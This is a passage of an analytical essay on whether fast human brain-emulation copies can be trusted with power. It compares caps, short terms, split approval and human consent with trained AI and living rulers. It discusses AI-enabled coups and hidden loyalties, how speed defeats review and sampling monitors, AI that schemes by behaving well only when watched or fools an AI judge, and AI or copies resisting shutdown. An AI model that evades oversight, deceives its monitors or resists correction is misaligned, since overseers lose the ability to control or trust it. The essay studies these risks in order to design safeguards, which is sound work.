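Other pressures favor trustworthy personalities. Employers already pay for integrity tests, and a buyer who could choose between two equally able copies would presumably take the one less likely to steal. Copying makes reputation more valuable because one person's record applies to thousands of workers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse a loan to any upload if another copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay similarly suggested that owners could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often.

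Suppose a clan has 10,000 copies that each earn it $1,000 a year. If one copy steals $50,000 and the scandal costs the clan 1% of its business, the clan loses $100,000 a year, so it has good reason to watch its members and compensate their victims. But if all 10,000 copies could seize the companies they work for on the same day, they would no longer need a reputation. The pressure to protect a reputation therefore works well against theft and fraud but poorly against a takeover.

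Selection also favors honesty mainly toward the employer, since even a smuggler wants a bookkeeper who is honest with him. It would favor trustworthiness toward people in general only if customers, courts and the public could punish employers for what their copies did to outsiders.

### Limiting who may copy whom

A law could cap the number of copies of any person at, say, 1,000. This would keep one person's copies from outnumbering everyone else, but it wouldn't stop a personality type from spreading, because an employer could scan 1,000 similar people and copy each of them 1,000 times. Dearnaley proposes that all copies of a person share one vote, which would stop anyone from winning an election by copying themselves. Both rules protect people by limiting how much influence an untrustworthy copy can gain through numbers, but neither makes any copy more trustworthy.

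Hanson has long doubted that bans would last. Without an international agreement, uploading would start elsewhere, and some people might do it secretly. He warned that a delay could make matters worse, since computers would be cheaper by then and the first few dozen originals could fill almost every job before anyone caught up. He preferred to tax copies and give the money to people who lost their wages.

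Evasion is a serious problem because the evaders multiply. If a law froze copying and 99% of copies obeyed it, while the other 1% grew secretly by 5% a week, the lawbreakers would be half the population in 95 weeks, and the law would have selected for people willing to break it. Inspectors could look for the computers and electricity that so many copies need. They would have more trouble with stolen files, because thieves would not seek permission to copy them.

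Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control selection in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. A smaller power that protected leisure and friendship even when this reduced output would fall behind rivals that didn't. Preventing ruthlessly competitive minds from arising wouldn't work either, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to multiply. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of mind that people value, so that competition would still be useful but wouldn't drive those minds out.

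He didn't think individuals would pay for this voluntarily. A million people may all want a world with humor and friendship in it, but each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference. Even if people did pay, more productive minds might eventually rob the minds those people were protecting.

A ruling group of regularly restored copies could enforce such a policy for a very long time. It could require copies to be considerate of outsiders, which no employer has much reason to do. But it would preserve its own faults just as reliably, and Bostrom warned that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. If screening had let through someone who would abuse power, and the group consisted of that person's copies, nobody outside it could replace them.

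## Deciding how much speed and authority to allow

Death is the most reliable limit on human rulers, and a government of restored copies would escape it. Nobody managed to remove Mao Zedong or Francisco Franco from power, so their rule ended only when they died. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his widow and other close allies. Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and the country held free elections nineteen months after his death.

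Fatigue limits rulers too. A president who reads a page every two minutes for ten hours a day gets through 300 pages, so officials have to read the rest and make most of the decisions. Each of those officials can delay a decision or tell a journalist about it. A copy running 1,000 times as fast could read 300,000 pages a day and might see no need to delegate.

### The supporters a ruler has to satisfy

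Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) use "selectorate" to mean everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and "winning coalition" to mean the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as honest courts, or on private rewards for the coalition.

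In one example, a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to every person in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can offer them $100 each instead, which they would prefer. A leader who needs 100 can offer only $10 each, so the supporters would rather have the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when the leader needs 50 of them, since each would get $20 either way. The public does better under the leader who needs more supporters, even if both leaders are equally selfish.

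Supporters are more loyal when the leader's rivals have many other people to choose from. Suppose a leader and a challenger each need ten supporters, and a current supporter expects to get $50 a year for ten more years. After winning, the challenger could pick any ten members of the selectorate. If the selectorate has 20 members, a supporter who defects has a 50% chance of a place in the new coalition, so the challenger must pay them about $250 in advance to make up for the risk. With 1,000 members, the chance falls to 1% and the payment rises to $495.

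Copying reduces the number of human supporters a ruler needs and increases the number of possible replacements for them. A ruler whose soldiers and clerks are obedient machines needs very few, perhaps only those who control the electricity. A general who knows that a tested copy could take over the job tomorrow has no bargaining power. Copies of the ruler would be less certain to obey than machines, since each might want to rule.

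The theory is more useful for asking whom a ruler needs than for predicting how long the ruler will last. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the 2003 book version measured the sizes of its two groups badly, and that it is hard to say who belongs to either group in autocracies without working rules of succession.

Rulers also need the cooperation of taxpayers. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, since healthy people work harder and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, that reason would disappear. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares this with states that live on oil and need little of their citizens' labor. The paper exaggerates when it says that most people in such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Some oil states spend heavily on their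 citizens but give them little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, also spends heavily on its citizens, and they have kept their say. So a country that plans to rely on copies for its income would be wise to settle first who controls them.

### Coups that need few people

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Several commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. According to a LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, researchers model coups as coordination games, in which each soldier's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Democracies rely on this need for coordination. Their main protections are a widely accepted idea of who is in charge, many offices that can block an order, and professional norms, all of which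 depend on a usurper needing many people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what happens without that need in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law.
- Whoever builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might survive into later systems that they help to design.
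- A small group could have sole use of AI that is extremely good at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive use of the strongest ones.

A copy could produce each of these dangers without anyone tampering with it. If a ministry employs a copy of a company's founder, the copy presumably still cares about the company. A fast copy of a gifted strategist is an exceptional capability, and its owner may be the only person who can use it. A perfectly loyal copy might also serve an owner who is planning a coup, so testing the copy's character gives only partial protection.

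Copies have one advantage over obedient machines because they can refuse orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles, judged that it was false and reported a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could leave room for such disobedience. A faithful copy of Petrov would leave that room, but a leader planning a coup would choose someone else to copy, and could choose the same person for every post. If an order has to pass through 20 different commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If the 20 are copies that respond alike, the chance is 10%.

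### What a review means at high speed

Human institutions supervise people on a schedule that suits human lives. The table shows how long some ordinary intervals last for a copy.

| Calendar time | Speed factor 10 | Speed factor 100 | Speed factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour meeting | 10 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Week between reviews | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| One-year court case | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
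| Four-year term of office | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

As Qureshi reports, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. A board that gives a fast copy one day's notice of a question gives it 2.7 years to prepare, while the board members may have spent an evening on the papers. They will see a colleague who gives good answers after a day's thought, and could easily forget how much longer the copy had to prepare.

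A manager who meets an employee once a week would have to meet a copy at a speed factor of 1,000 every ten minutes to supervise it as closely. If the copy writes ten pages in each of its own days, it produces 10,000 pages a calendar day, enough to occupy 33 full-time readers. An owner could have people read a random 1% instead. If a kind of misconduct showed on 500 of the pages, they would almost certainly find it, but if it showed on five, they would have only about a 5% chance. Sampling is therefore a poor way to prevent a single terrible act, though it works well for discovering bad habits.

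Speed gives the copy less of an advantage when its work depends on people or physical processes it can't speed up. It can draft a thousand contracts overnight, but a seller still takes a week to sign one, and concrete still takes days to harden. Supervisors will get more from their time if they check payments, signatures, hiring and shipments than if they try to follow the copy's thinking. A court can also pause the copy until a case is over, so that it experiences no time during the case instead of a thousand years. This works only if the court can order the pause early and the owner can do without the copy's work.

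### Persuading the people in charge

A copy that can persuade people can gain influence without holding any office. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to random members of the public moved participants' ratings by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours. AI moved them by about 14 points.

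The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were true.

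A fast copy of a good debater would have the same advantage without being any cleverer than the debater. In 95 seconds, a copy with a speed factor of 1,000 has the equivalent of 26 hours to research and write its reply. The experiment limited speed and length together, so we can't tell which limit was responsible for the effect. If it was mostly the length limit, an owner could get much of the protection by requiring short messages.

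Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But many decisions are made the same day. Among people who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. If all nine members of a board opposed a proposal and changed their minds independently at those rates, a majority would end up supporting it 45% of the time with the AI and 4–16% of the time with a human. Real directors would have firmer opinions than people in an online survey and would influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how much a vote can amplify a difference between individuals.

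Covert persuasion of the public looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

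The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to discuss basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The remarks were brief, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch such a campaign by comparing a chatbot's answers, because the persuasion has to appear in what it writes.

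That is good news about a copy that answers the public's questions, but it is less relevant to a copy that reports to a board. The board has to discuss the subject the copy cares about for as long as the decision takes, which is close to the setup in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. An owner could have a copy of someone else argue the opposite side at the same speed and length, which would help if the two really disagree. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were bad at noticing false claims, and a debate between two fast copies could leave the board with more false claims.

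### Power before moral development

Wei Dai worried that even an AI that sincerely wanted to help might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give more or less random answers. Such an AI might also produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments simply because someone asked it for arguments.

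Whether speed makes a copy safer as it takes on authority depends on how people learn to use power well. If they learn mainly by reflecting, speed helps, because a fast copy has years to think about each new responsibility. But a new manager also learns from other people's reactions, such as an employee resigning in tears or a colleague saying a joke wasn't funny. If the manager's copy runs 1,000 times as fast as a human and still gets these corrections at the usual rate per calendar year, it gets a thousandth as many per year of its own experience. It may develop a detailed theory of good management before anyone tells it about its first mistake.

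People usually gain power in steps over their careers. The hotelier may have run one hotel for five years before running ten, and seen how the early decisions turned out. An owner could do the same with a copy by letting it spend $1 million, then $10 million once the results are in. If a cheap roof takes two winters to leak, the copy should wait two winters for more authority over roofs, however many years it has spent thinking about them. This is slow, and it tests judgment better than it tests loyalty, because a copy that wanted the largest budget would have good reason to handle the smaller ones well.

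### What each limit buys and costs

**A cap on speed** mainly limits how much value drift and honest mistakes can grow between reviews, and it should also reduce the copy's advantage in argument. If people can review the copy every *r* weeks and don't want it to live through more than *T* weeks between reviews, it should run at most *T*/*r* times as fast as a human. With weekly reviews and a limit of three months (13 weeks), the cap is 13 times human speed.

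Only if the work divides into parts could the owner match the output of one copy at a speed factor of 1,000 by running 77 copies at this speed, though this would increase correlated failure. A long proof in which each step depends on the last would take 77 times as long as it would with the single faster copy.

Whether a company can keep the cap and still compete depends on how much of its work is thinking. Suppose a new hotel needs ten years of thinking and two years of building. A capped copy finishes in 33 months, and a rival at a speed factor of 1,000 finishes in 24. A careful hotel company could accept the nine-month delay. A software company, where nearly all the work is thinking, would lose its customers. Eckersley and Sandberg preferred emulation to arrive while computers were slow, and one advantage of that timing is that it would have capped everyone at once.

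**Short terms** address drift and the gradual growth of a personal following. Each term needs a limit in both subjective and calendar time, because drift depends on how long the copy has lived, while human followers become loyal and human rivals lose heart in calendar time. The six months of a Roman dictator would be 500 years for a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, so a calendar limit alone would do nothing about drift. A limit of two subjective years alone would end the term after 17 hours, and a series of such terms could keep the same person in charge for decades. If each term restarts the same file, the following passes to the next copy, much as a president can rule through a chosen successor, so the office has to go to a copy of someone else.

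Rotating someone out of a role loses experience, as restarts do. Short absences lose little, though, and some banks already require traders to take two weeks off in a row so that a colleague sees their accounts. Employers would probably keep a rule like this voluntarily, because it protects them from fraud. They would be less likely to rotate out an outstanding chief executive while their competitors kept theirs.

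**A narrow remit** limits the damage from any kind of failure by restricting what the copy can control. The hotelier's copy might set room prices and order furniture, but have no power to buy companies, borrow money or direct other copies. The drawback is that the copy can't make decisions that span departments, such as closing the restaurant to pay for a new wing, which are the main reason to have a brilliant manager. It could still recommend them to a human.

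Companies would accept narrow remits fairly readily, since specialists are often better at their jobs. But remits are hard to keep narrow because each extension saves time and looks harmless, and they widen faster in emergencies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that leaders in a conflict may become more willing to give AI systems sensitive information, control over actions and freedom from human approval, so that signs of trouble go unnoticed for longer. It also says AI could improve record keeping and reduce corruption, depending on whether it helps human overseers or replaces them. If a remit expired after each emergency, as the early Roman dictator's did, someone would at least have to argue for extending it.

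**Splitting authority among copies of different people** addresses abuse of office and takeover. The copies can stay fast, because the checkers run at the same speed as the decision-makers. The LessWrong post recommends requiring several parties to approve important actions, and suggests using AI systems with different allegiances to check one another. Suppose each of three copies would independently approve an abusive plan 10% of the time and wrongly reject a good one 10% of the time.

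| Who must approve | Abusive plans approved | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of three copies to agree improves on a single copy in both respects, though it means running two more copies and allowing time for them to argue. Firms and governments could afford that even when their rivals don't do it, and I think it is the limit most likely to survive competition. But the $1,000 example points to a serious weakness. Three copies who share control need only one another's support, so they could take $333 each instead of providing a public good worth $20 to each. Even copies that aren't especially wicked could notice this, and they would have subjective centuries to do so. The public good would be the better deal only if the group that has to agree had more than 50 members, or included some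 who answer to people outside it.

**Human consent for irreversible acts** is meant to prevent extinction and takeover. It would cover acts such as using lethal force, releasing a new organism, changing the rules of succession, or making more copies. It would miss most bribery and favoritism, but people can correct those afterwards. The rule adds little work if irreversible acts are rare. Suppose a copy runs 1,000 times faster than a human and makes 10,000 decisions in each year it experiences. If one decision in 10,000 is irreversible, the copy sends its overseers about three requests a day, which they can consider properly. If one in 100 is, it sends 274 a day, and they will soon approve requests without reading them.

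A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Suppose a town lets a copy run its water, then its buses, then its police. The town could take back any one of these services, but after ten years nobody may remember how to run all three. A yearly test in which people run the services themselves would reveal this, though it would disrupt the buses for a week.

Most owners would gladly require a copy to get their consent before doing anything drastic, because that protects them. But it wouldn't protect the public from an owner who wants a coup. To do that, the rule would have to require consent from people whom neither the owner nor the copy can dismiss. Few owners would volunteer for such a rule, so a legislature would have to impose it, preferably before the owners became too powerful to regulate.

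This rule is hardest to keep in war. If one side waits ten minutes for a human to approve a strike, enemy copies with a speed factor of 1,000 have the equivalent of a week to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI should replace human operators. A country could still require human consent for nuclear weapons if enough of them would survive a first strike for it to retaliate later. For weapons that lose their value within minutes, it would probably keep the rule only if its rivals did too and each side could verify that the other was complying.

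## Comparing a human copy with other holders of the same power

A copy that might well abuse its power could still be the right choice if the alternatives are worse. The same power could go to an AI whose motives came from training instead of from one particular person, or to a living person who commands obedient AI. A third option is to give no mind that much speed or authority.

The ranking depends partly on how bad each disaster would be. For example, a copy might have a 19% chance of setting up a lasting dictatorship and a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while a trained AI has a 1% chance of the first and a 4% chance of the second. If a dictatorship counts as one unit of harm and extinction as *k* units, the expected harm is 0.19 + 0.01*k* for the copy and 0.01 + 0.04*k* for the AI. The two are equal when *k* is 6. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as dictatorship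 should therefore choose the copy, even though it is four times as likely to end in disaster, while someone who puts the ratio at three should choose the AI.

### Why some researchers wanted copies first

Around 2010, almost everyone at a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, hoped that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. The exceptions were people trying to build such AI without working on its safety. One researcher explained that they would take high-fidelity emulations if they could get them, but feared that the necessary brain science would first produce AI that borrowed the brain's methods but had no human upbringing or feelings.

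Those who preferred a copy were comparing it with an AI that nobody knew how to make safe, so their preference was modest praise. They still had some good reasons for it. A copy probably cares whether people exist. People also have long experience of greed, vanity and fear of losing office, and have built courts and audits to deal with them. Finally, an AI can work even if its developers neglect safety, whereas a copy that works at all should be fairly close to the person.

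Copying a human lowers the risk of extinction through indifference but raises the risk of deliberate cruelty, which some victims would consider worse than death. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might kill everyone for their atoms, but it would have no interest in making them suffer, whereas a vengeful person might.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to have uploads do AI safety research, a less powerful job than governing. The argument for using them instead of language models is that an upload of a human might come with a better guarantee of good motives. A researcher whose colleagues check every result needs much less trust than a ruler does, so someone could support this plan and still refuse to let a copy govern.

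### Dearnaley's ranking and Dai's proposal

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley considers disaster significantly more likely from uploading without aligned AI than from AI without uploading. Dearnaley thinks only aligned AI could make uploading safe, by running a legal system at least twice as smart as the smartest upload, and that people who hope uploads will solve the problem of aligning AI have the order wrong.

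Much of this ranking assumes that uploads would race to make themselves more intelligent, and such uploads would soon stop being faithful copies. The ranking applies less strongly to a copy that is merely fast. A commenter also objected that engineers would have complete access to an upload's brain and could edit and monitor it, perhaps with better results than with an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter called this dystopian but would accept it to save humanity. Such editing would also turn the copy into a designed mind that started from a human brain.

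Wei Dai suggested in 2018 that AI could move power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to AI designed from the start to be safe, or that it could help people reflect more carefully while they kept the power. Rohin Shah was pessimistic about the first idea because he didn't see how to build a safe AI without relying on humans to say what good behavior is. He hoped instead that training could correct the supervisors' faults.

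Paul Christiano replied that people both teach an AI and use it. Developers can choose and train the teachers, but they can't replace the public, who will use the AI to get what they want. So good teachers might produce an AI that faithfully serves a bad user. Dai's first idea avoids this by giving the power to the AI itself, but people may then be unable to correct its designers' mistakes. An owner can choose whom to copy from among people with known records, whereas the makers of Dai's designed AI would have to succeed at something nobody has yet done.

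### Byrnes on ruthless AI

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default treat people far worse than most humans would. He sees only two ways an AI could find actions good enough to found companies or invent new sciences. It can imitate skilled people, or it can have goals and search for whatever achieves them. He argues that the search makes the AI ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that. A ruthless AI would treat "it's good if the human is happy" as a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" as "it's bad to get caught lying".

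Byrnes thinks current language models aren't ruthless because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people. But he doesn't think imitation can take them far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress that humans have made since the Stone Age, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep, and he argues that the choice would have to depend on results. What they had learned from people would matter less over time. He therefore expects ruthlessness whether superintelligence comes from modified language models or from a new design.

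Humans also pursue outcomes, yet they built a civilization without most of them being ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts that evolution gave people, and says nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent. He allows that a kind AI might need to grow up in a human body and community, at human speed, which would be impractical. A faithful copy of an adult has already had that childhood. If Byrnes is right, that is a strong reason to prefer a copy to a superintelligence that learns from results. The advantage would shrink if the owner tried to improve the copy by rewarding it for results.

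Byrnes's argument gives no reason to think humans are safer than we already thought, so it doesn't help an owner choose between a copy and a living ruler. When a commenter suggested that the argument implied people shouldn't get too much power either, Byrnes replied that the way to find out was to study people who have had absolute power. He offered no opinion on what their record shows.

Another commenter thought that training could reproduce what happened in evolution. People who only pretended to be loyal risked losing their friends, so they did better by being truly loyal, and developers can examine an AI much more closely than friends can examine each other. Byrnes answered that a clever schemer can act as a kind agent would whenever someone might be watching. The commenter expected the checks to improve along with the AI. If they do, pretending may no longer be an advantage, but the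 overseers of a fast copy would also have to keep up with it, and they may fail too.

### How much human-likeness a job requires

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that current methods give AI a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world that is worthless to humans. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, accepts that the drives may be strange but denies that disaster follows. He argues that strange drives would be disastrous in a mind that people allowed to reshape the future without correction, but that an AI that follows instructions only needs to avoid dangerous actions, such as resisting shutdown, in the situations it actually meets to be safe.

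Carlsmith compares this to software that recognizes cats. Doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the software, so it evidently doesn't see cats as we do, but it can still be reliable on new photographs. Similarly, an AI might learn "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. Two honest people may disagree about unusual cases too, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous. A slightly wrong idea of a cat causes more trouble if the task is to create the most catlike image possible, and Carlsmith thinks a mind trying to create the best possible future faces a similar problem.

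A faithful human copy may be a poor choice for both unlimited power and a subordinate job. If small errors in values are disastrous in a mind with unlimited power, the ordinary differences between people may be disastrous too, so being human is not enough to qualify a copy for that power. In a subordinate job, a faithful copy would resist death and brainwashing, as Carlsmith notes people generally do, whereas developers can at least try to train an AI to accept shutdown and correction. Carlsmith adds that the characters of current AI systems may already be closer to some ideals of virtue than those of many humans.

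Human-likeness makes a mind easier to predict. A copy also has an advantage in testing, because its owner can give it more authority without changing the mind they tested. In Carlsmith's example, people could get to know a brain emulation well and then give it an important job, but it would be foolish to give it an intelligence-enhancing drug at the same time. AI developers could also give a finished model more authority without changing it, but competition may push them to put a new and more capable model in charge instead.

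One commenter doubted that an AI trained mainly for results would internalize rules. People keep to rules partly because they care what kind of person they are, whereas the AI might treat a rule as an obstacle and look for a route the rule doesn't mention. Carlsmith agrees that such loopholes are a real problem. He is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability than about superintelligence, but still calls alien AI "extremely scary".

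### Improving on the available people

AI developers can try to produce a better character than any candidate for copying has. A faithful copy rules this out by definition.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce misbehavior in older Claude models. Training a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas like the blackmail scenarios. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI behaving well also helped. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of research papers, warns that such training also makes the test a less useful sign of how the model will behave elsewhere.

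It is also unclear how long the improvements last. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on reducing ten kinds of failure in other models, but nobody tested whether the gains survived a lot of further reward-based training on other tasks. Byrnes gives a reason to think they might not. He thinks telling a model that it is honest works because people who call themselves honest in human writing usually behave that way. There is less reason to expect this to work as later training moves the model further from human writing. He thinks a separate AI judge wouldn't solve this, because a model under strong pressure to please the judge would learn to fool it.

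Kutasov and colleagues' findings strengthen the case for a trained AI over a copy, mainly for work that resembles situations developers can test. The advantage is less certain in unfamiliar jobs, such as governing a country, where developers can't easily check beforehand whether the training has worked. A copy's good record is also weak evidence in those jobs. The uncertainty about training counts against a living ruler with obedient AI too, because the obedience has to come from training. If the persona selection model is right, a trained assistant is a character drawn from human writing, so it may be more like a copy than its origins suggest.

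### The hotelier and the hotelier's copy

The fairest way to compare a copy with a living ruler is to use the same person for both. A living hotelier who commands obedient AI ages only one year per calendar year, will eventually die, has friends who think at the same speed, and doesn't expect an owner to delete them when the job is done. These differences should make the living hotelier less likely to change, or to seize power out of desperation. But a copy can be restarted from a file and tested a thousand times, which is impossible with the living hotelier.

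The living hotelier also needs the AI to obey. If there is a two-in-seven chance that the hotelier would abuse great power, and an independent 10% chance that the AI would do something terrible against orders, the chance that at least one of these happens is 36%. For a copy that does the work itself, the risk is 29% before counting value drift or fear of deletion. Those could easily add more than seven percentage points for a copy that runs for centuries, but probably not for one that runs for a week.

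In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one commenter would have preferred extinction to an AI that obeyed the people most likely to control it. The commenter didn't trust voters either, since a few decades ago they might have used such an AI to "cure" gay people by force. Someone else replied that a ruler with obedient AI could be generous with almost no sacrifice, just by telling it to improve everyone's life. Anyone slightly more kind than cruel would then be good enough, though no ruler in history has been secure enough to test this.

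This reply is partly right, because many rulers do their worst when they are afraid of losing power. But some people enjoy making decisions for others, and free wealth wouldn't change that. By the reply's own account, a cruel ruler could also make suffering permanent. A copy could be equally secure only if its owner gave up the ability to stop it.

### Giving the power to nobody

Another participant in online debates about AI risk ranked a moratorium far above uploads, and uploads above superintelligence built with machine learning. The participant worried that even the nicest person, if run for millions of subjective years, might destroy humanity by accident, perhaps in a physics experiment. Or they might upload everyone into a hive mind because their calculations favored it and because talking to people at one word a week was so boring. If people speak at 150 words a minute, a copy that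 waits a week for each word is running about 1.5 million times faster than they are. Even at 1,000 times human speed, it would wait about seven minutes for each word.

Refusing to run a copy works best if nobody worse takes the power instead. Suppose the copy has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's AI has a 40% chance. If running the copy would stop the rival, refusing is safer only when the chance that the rival goes ahead is below 25%. But to stop the rival, the copy would need enough power to overrule everyone else who might build a dangerous AI. If running the copy wouldn't stop the rival, it would only add the copy's risk to the rival's.

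People who think that somebody must end up with such power usually assume that attackers will have a large advantage over defenders, so that the first group to build an all-powerful AI wins. Carlsmith thinks nobody has adequately justified this assumption. Even if it is right, he would rather ask AI that safely follows instructions to help find a solution than choose a ruler now. That solution might include some restrictions on AI development.
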